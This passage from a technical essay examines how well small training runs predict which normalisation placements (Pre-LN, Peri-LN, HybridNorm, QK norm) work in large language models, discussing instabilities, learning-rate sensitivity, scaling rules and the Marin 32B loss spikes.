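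The average gain more than doubled, from 0.005 to 0.012. This happened even though Zhao and colleagues had picked these designs for their good results at 1.2 billion parameters, and designs picked that way usually look worse on a second test. The modifications may help larger models more, or the larger baseline may have scored about 0.007 too low by chance. Training that baseline with two more seeds would help to show which explanation is right. The larger models were also trained on only about 8 tokens per parameter, compared with 19 for the smaller ones, so they were at an earlier stage of training.

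Other studies don't suggest a general rule about size. In Kim and colleagues' runs, Peri-LN's lead over Pre-LN in loss barely changed between 400 million and 3.2 billion parameters, while Mix-LN's lead in the paper that introduced it halved between 71 million and 1 billion. Fitted scaling laws can't yet predict the gap at much larger sizes, since Lourie and colleagues' forecast for Pre-LN and Post-LN depended on an assumption about irreducible loss.

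The ranking at 1.2 billion parameters didn't carry over to 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two sizes, although the scores in their table give −0.43. With seven designs, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Most of the order at 1.2 billion parameters was probably noise, because six of the seven scores were within 0.003 of each other, about the typical difference between two runs of one design. But the designs with QK norm took the top three places at 3 billion parameters, which may mean that QK norm becomes more useful as models grow.

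These runs also show a gain from Peri-LN at both sizes, though each gain comes from a single run. The gain at 1.2 billion parameters was not statistically significant after Bonferroni correction. The gain at 3 billion is about three times the typical difference between two runs at 1.2 billion, but nobody has measured how much runs vary at 3 billion. The results are consistent with the suggestion that Peri-LN helps most when Pre-LN has no QK norm. Zhao and colleagues didn't train Peri-LN with QK norm, so their runs can't show whether the gains from Peri-LN and QK norm overlap.

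### Why did HybridNorm fail?

HybridNorm scored 0.007 above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion it diverged with all three seeds, at steps 2,800, 2,900 and 3,500 of 44,000. Three failures so close together are unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to the Post-LN norm around the feed-forward sublayer. They argue that Post-LN amplifies the variance of activations with depth, and that the 28-layer model crossed a threshold that the 24-layer model stayed below. Their measurements don't show this build-up. The gradient norm stayed at 0.18 to 0.19, the same as the baseline's, until shortly before each failure. They cite Xiong and colleagues for the mechanism, but Xiong's analysis found that Post-LN resets the variance at every layer, and that it is the gradient near the output that is large.

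Width may also explain why HybridNorm failed in the larger model, which has 17% more layers but is 50% wider. Wider models usually need lower learning rates. Li, Han and colleagues trained HybridNorm at 1.3 billion parameters with a learning rate of 0.0004, but it diverged at 0.001. The highest stable learning rate for a wider model could easily be below the 0.0003 that Zhao and colleagues used. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a retuned recipe might stabilise HybridNorm, and claim only that it fails under the shared one.

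The design they tested also seems to differ from the original. Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HybridNorm*, defined a block as

$$y=x+A_{QKV}(x),\qquad x'=\mathrm{Norm}(y)+F(\mathrm{Norm}(y))$$

where $A_{QKV}$ is attention with normalised queries, keys and values, and $F$ is the feed-forward sublayer. The version that Zhao and colleagues describe is

$$y=x+A(\mathrm{Norm}(x)),\qquad x'=\mathrm{Norm}\big(y+F(y)\big)$$

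It has no norms on the queries, keys or values, so nothing directly limits the attention logits. It also passes an unnormalised vector to the feed-forward sublayer. Small changes like these can matter a lot. When Zhuo and colleagues removed only the norm on the values, their 550-million-parameter model diverged.

Depth alone didn't stop the original design from training. Zhuo and colleagues trained it with 29 layers, one more than the model that failed, at the same peak learning rate. Ordinary Post-LN did not converge in their experiment. But their 29-layer model was only 1,024 wide, compared with 3,072 for the model that failed, so the result is only weak evidence about models that are both deep and wide.

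The two studies also initialised their models differently. Zhuo and colleagues tried HybridNorm with several schemes and chose one that shrinks the last matrix of each sublayer according to the model's depth. With that scheme, HybridNorm had a perplexity of 20.00 and Pre-LN 20.44. With a plain scheme, Pre-LN did better, with 20.29 against HybridNorm's 20.44. Zhao and colleagues used one initialisation for every design. Their result shows that a design that helps at one size can fail at the next under a fixed recipe, but not that the original HybridNorm is unstable at 3 billion parameters.

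### How often does a small run pick the better option?

Choosing training data is the best-studied use of proxy experiments. *DataDecide* (2025) covers 25 datasets and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with up to 100 billion training tokens. Ranking the datasets by results at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. Predicting results on MMLU and ARC took much less compute than predicting results on HellaSwag, and results on SocialIQA were difficult to predict from any size.

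That 80% probably doesn't apply to normalisation placement, because two datasets usually differ by more than two placements do. If the true gap between two designs is $\delta$ at both sizes, and single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, one small run of each puts them in the right order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the noise floor that Zhao and colleagues measured, this is 96% for a gap of 0.005 in average accuracy, 75% for 0.002 and 63% for 0.001. More seeds would improve these odds, but they can't help if the true gap changes with size.

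Methods that work for comparing datasets may be wrong for comparing architectures. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) recommends training proxy models at learning rates of about 0.000001 to 0.00001, 10 to 100 times lower than usual, because dataset rankings then carry over better to larger models. In a study of normalisation placement, such low rates would hide one of the main differences between designs, which is how high a learning rate they tolerate.

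### Making a small model fail like a large one

Raising the learning rate can cause an instability in a small model that would otherwise appear only in a large one. Attention-logit growth, which QK norm is meant to prevent, had disrupted the training of a 22-billion-parameter vision model. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) used higher learning rates to reproduce this failure in Pre-LN language models as small as a few million parameters. QK norm prevented it in these models, as it had in the large one.

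They summarised each design by its learning-rate sensitivity, the average amount by which the final loss exceeds the best loss as the learning rate varies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta\in[a,b]}\Big[\min\big(\ell(\eta),\ell_0\big)-\ell^*\Big]$$

Here $\ell(\eta)$ is the final validation loss at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell^*$ is the lowest loss across the rates tried, and $\ell_0$ is the loss before training, which caps the penalty for a diverged run. They normally used seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The losses below are invented. The initial loss is 10.4, and each diverged run is assigned that value.

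| Learning rate | Loss without QK norm | Loss with QK norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| 0.001 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 0.003 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 0.01 | 3.30 | 3.20 |
| 0.03 | 3.50 | 3.30 |
| 0.1 | diverged | 3.40 |
| 0.3 | diverged | 3.60 |
| Learning-rate sensitivity | 2.13 | 0.11 |

Both designs have the same best loss, so a comparison of tuned models would find no difference between them. The sensitivity shows which design is more likely to fail when scaled up without retuning. In the real runs, the learning rate at which models without QK norm diverged fell as the models grew. With QK norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained without diverging even at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity still rose with model size both with and without QK norm, and it rose faster when the models became deeper than when they became wider.

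Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a training failure. They recorded the largest attention logit early in training, fitted a curve to its growth with model size at each learning rate, and noticed that every model with a logit above 10,000 had diverged. The curve for a learning rate of 0.01 predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model without QK norm would exceed that threshold. They trained one, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value. A separate test supports the threshold. When they forced the logits of a 10-million-parameter model up to about 1,000, its loss got worse, and at 10,000 it did worse than a model with no attention or feed-forward sublayers.

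They also found that Adam's updates became too small in the largest models. Adam divides each update by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, usually 0.00000001, and the gradients had shrunk to about the size of this constant. The final norm is one reason, because it divides gradients by the size of the residual stream. A Pre-LN model with a large stream could therefore run into this problem sooner than a model whose output norms limit the stream's size. Lowering the constant improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model, so a placement study can avoid the problem by changing one setting.

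Later researchers have used the method to study other failures and found more ways to provoke this one. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses learning-rate sensitivity to compare remedies for a different instability, in which the model's final logits drift to extreme values. It covers 420 models, six for each combination of seven learning rates, five model sizes and two ways of handling the embeddings. *MERIT* (2025) reports the same sharp rise in attention logits when GPT models train on very large batches. In *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025), the logits grew more with longer sequences, and the problem seemed to get worse in larger models. A small model trained on short sequences and small batches might therefore look stable at a learning rate that would destabilise the full-scale run.

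Another limitation of the method is that Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence but not fast loss spikes, in which the loss jumps and then often recovers. All their models used Pre-LN, so the threshold of 10,000 may not be right for other placements.

### A failure that smaller runs missed

In 2025, Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, couldn't keep training stable for a 32-billion-parameter model with a Llama 3 design, which uses Pre-LN and no QK norm. The team had scaled up nearly the same recipe from an 8-billion-parameter model that trained stably. The larger run had many more loss spikes, but at first it recovered from each one and was well ahead of the smaller models for the compute used. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that persistent spikes began around step 70,000. By step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the team could no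 longer prevent them, and after one spike the loss didn't return to its earlier level.

The team first tried several fixes that didn't change the architecture. They limited the size of gradients and updates, skipped steps with abnormally large updates, rebuilt the optimiser's state, and switched to another optimiser, Muon. Some fixes made the spikes smaller or delayed them, but none stopped them. The team then added QK norm to the weights from step 80,000 and briefly warmed up the learning rate again. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and there were no more spikes in the next 2.7 trillion tokens.

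The restarts came from the same point in training, so they are good evidence that QK norm solved the problem. It's less clear why the problem didn't appear in the smaller runs. Marin reports that trial runs at 22 billion and 70 billion parameters were also smooth without QK norm, so parameter count can't be the whole explanation. The 32-billion-parameter run used different data from the 8-billion-parameter model and batches several times larger, at about 34 million tokens. If large batches make attention logits grow faster, as *MERIT* suggests, batch size may have mattered as much as model size. The Marin team also note that Meta seems to have trained larger Llama 3 models without QK norm, and suggest that better-tuned settings might make it unnecessary.

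The failure came much later in training than placement experiments typically run. The main pretraining runs of Bertsch and colleagues lasted 140 billion tokens, about 5% of what Marin had trained on by step 80,000. A smooth loss curve in a run of that length doesn't show that a placement is stable for trillions of tokens.

Large runs that do finish are also hard to interpret. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion active per token, that trained on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike. It uses a version of Peri-LN that accounts for the model's depth. So training with Peri-LN can be stable at that size, but Arcee also used gated attention and Muon, and trained no Pre-LN model of that size for comparison.

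### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Some apparent effects of size come from using the same settings at every size. Researchers have worked out rules for adjusting the settings to the model's size, so that the best learning rate for a small model is also right for a large one.

The best known is muP (maximal update parametrisation), which deals with width. A linear layer computes each output by adding up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

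$$y_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{ji}\,x_i$$

Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. If those changes all push $y_j$ in the same direction, $y_j$ moves by about $\eta n$ times the typical size of $x_i$. Doubling the width then doubles the movement, so muP halves the learning rate for these layers. In the models of Zhao and colleagues, the width rose from 2,048 to 3,072, so muP would have cut this rate from 0.0003 to 0.0002.

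When Wortsman and colleagues tested a simple version of muP, the best learning rate stayed the same as models grew, which helps researchers find a good learning rate for a large model. But the models were just as sensitive to the learning rate as they were without muP, and they still needed QK norm at high learning rates.

Depth needs a separate rule. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), the best settings shifted as models got deeper, both under standard settings and under muP. Its alternative, CompleteP, keeps them nearly constant from 2 to 128 layers by shrinking what each sublayer adds to the residual stream:

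$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\frac{1}{L^{\alpha}}F_l(x_l)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $F_l$ includes any norm on the sublayer's input. CompleteP sets $\alpha$ to 1. An earlier proposal with $\alpha$ at 0.5 didn't keep the best settings constant. For example, if 64 outputs each have size 1 before scaling, then with $\alpha$ at 0.5 their scaled total has size 1 if they are independent, but 8 if training makes them all point the same way. With $\alpha$ at 1, the total has size 1 even if they all point the same way.

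The experiments behind this claim used only 300 million training tokens. In longer runs, with training data matched to model size, the loss depended much less on the exact learning rate. The rule may therefore matter less in practice than the short runs suggest.

Changing the placement can also break assumptions behind both rules. muP is derived on the assumption that a layer's inputs have the same typical size in small and large models. An input norm guarantees this, but under output norm each sublayer receives the raw residual stream, whose size changes with depth. Under output norm or Peri-LN, CompleteP's factor works only if it is applied after the norm on the sublayer's output, because that norm would otherwise cancel it.

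KEEL, the repaired Post-LN design by Chen and Wei, scales sublayer outputs with depth by the same rule as CompleteP, up to a constant. It multiplies the stream by the number of sublayers before each addition. The norm that follows cancels any common factor, so this is the same as dividing each sublayer's output by that number. Comparing KEEL with unscaled Pre-LN therefore changes the depth scaling as well as the placement. For a fair test across sizes, researchers need to check at two or more depths that their scaling rule keeps the best learning rate constant for each placement.

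### Differences that appear only with more training

Small runs can also miss real improvements. For Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens. Each configuration ran at its two or three best learning rates from a wider search. The Transformer experiments tested Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. (The Canon models also apply the rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head.)

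Earlier in the project, careful tuning had nearly eliminated most differences between architectures in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and the gain from Canon layers was generally smaller than the variation between seeds. In the new runs, Canon models scored 0.8 to 1.5 points higher on average over 13 benchmarks, and the worst Canon run beat the best ordinary one in every setting. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the ordinary model's final MMLU score. Allen-Zhu had also switched to a better dataset, so more training may not be the only reason the gain became clear.

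A null result at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens is therefore weak evidence that two designs are equal, and the runs of Zhao and colleagues were less than a quarter as long. In the original HybridNorm experiments, the ranking of two norm placements may have changed with longer training. In 1.2-billion-parameter models, plain HybridNorm averaged 0.4 points below Pre-LN after 200 billion tokens and 0.3 points above it after a trillion. Both differences are small enough to be noise, so the change of sign may mean nothing, but nobody could have predicted the later result from the earlier one.

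Even Allen-Zhu's largest runs fail to produce some abilities. In one test, the model is given the birth years of three people and told that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three. It must then give the birth year of someone in the second group without writing out any reasoning. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers scored about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the test included 500 tokens of unrelated text. No other model reliably beat guessing. A single run at that size costs roughly $100,000 and still can't show which architecture would be better at such questions.

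A model can also do well on standard measures despite a weakness that a direct test easily finds. Models that replace attention with a simpler recurrent memory matched or beat Transformers on the usual benchmarks in these runs, but were worse at retrieving a fact from only 500 tokens of text. In OlmPool, short-context scores did not predict long-context scores. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing softmax with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 0.16. They attribute this drop to the model's failure to concentrate attention on one token, but the drops they describe on individual tasks add up to at most 0.11, which leaves part of it unexplained.

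Allen-Zhu trains models with fewer than 100 million parameters on artificial tasks that isolate one skill, such as reasoning in several steps. Results on these tasks predicted several of the architectural differences that appeared in the large runs, including the benefit of Canon layers. The same approach could test whether normalisation placement affects retrieval or reasoning. But Allen-Zhu also used these tasks to design Canon layers, so predicting the benefit of those layers doesn't show that the tasks would predict the effects of normalisation equally well.

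### What each prediction needs

| Prediction about large models | How well small runs have done | Evidence a placement study needs |
|---|---|---|
| One design is better | Good for large effects: all nine modifications that finished at both sizes kept their sign | A difference well above the noise floor, with the same sign at two or more sizes and several baseline seeds at each |
| How much better it is | Mixed: some gaps stayed constant, others halved or doubled | Three or more sizes, with the learning rate tuned or correctly scaled at each and a similar number of tokens per parameter |
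| How several designs rank | Poor when the designs are close: the order of seven candidates did not carry over from 1.2 billion to 3 billion parameters | Gaps larger than the noise, and repeated runs of the leading designs near the target size |
| The design trains stably | Poor at ordinary settings, better when researchers deliberately push small models towards failure | Learning-rate sweeps at several sizes, trends in attention logits and gradients, and a long run with the intended depth, width and batch size |
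| The design has abilities that appear late or at scale | Poor: real differences can be invisible at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens | Direct tests of the ability, long training runs, and small artificial tasks whose predictions have been checked in large models |
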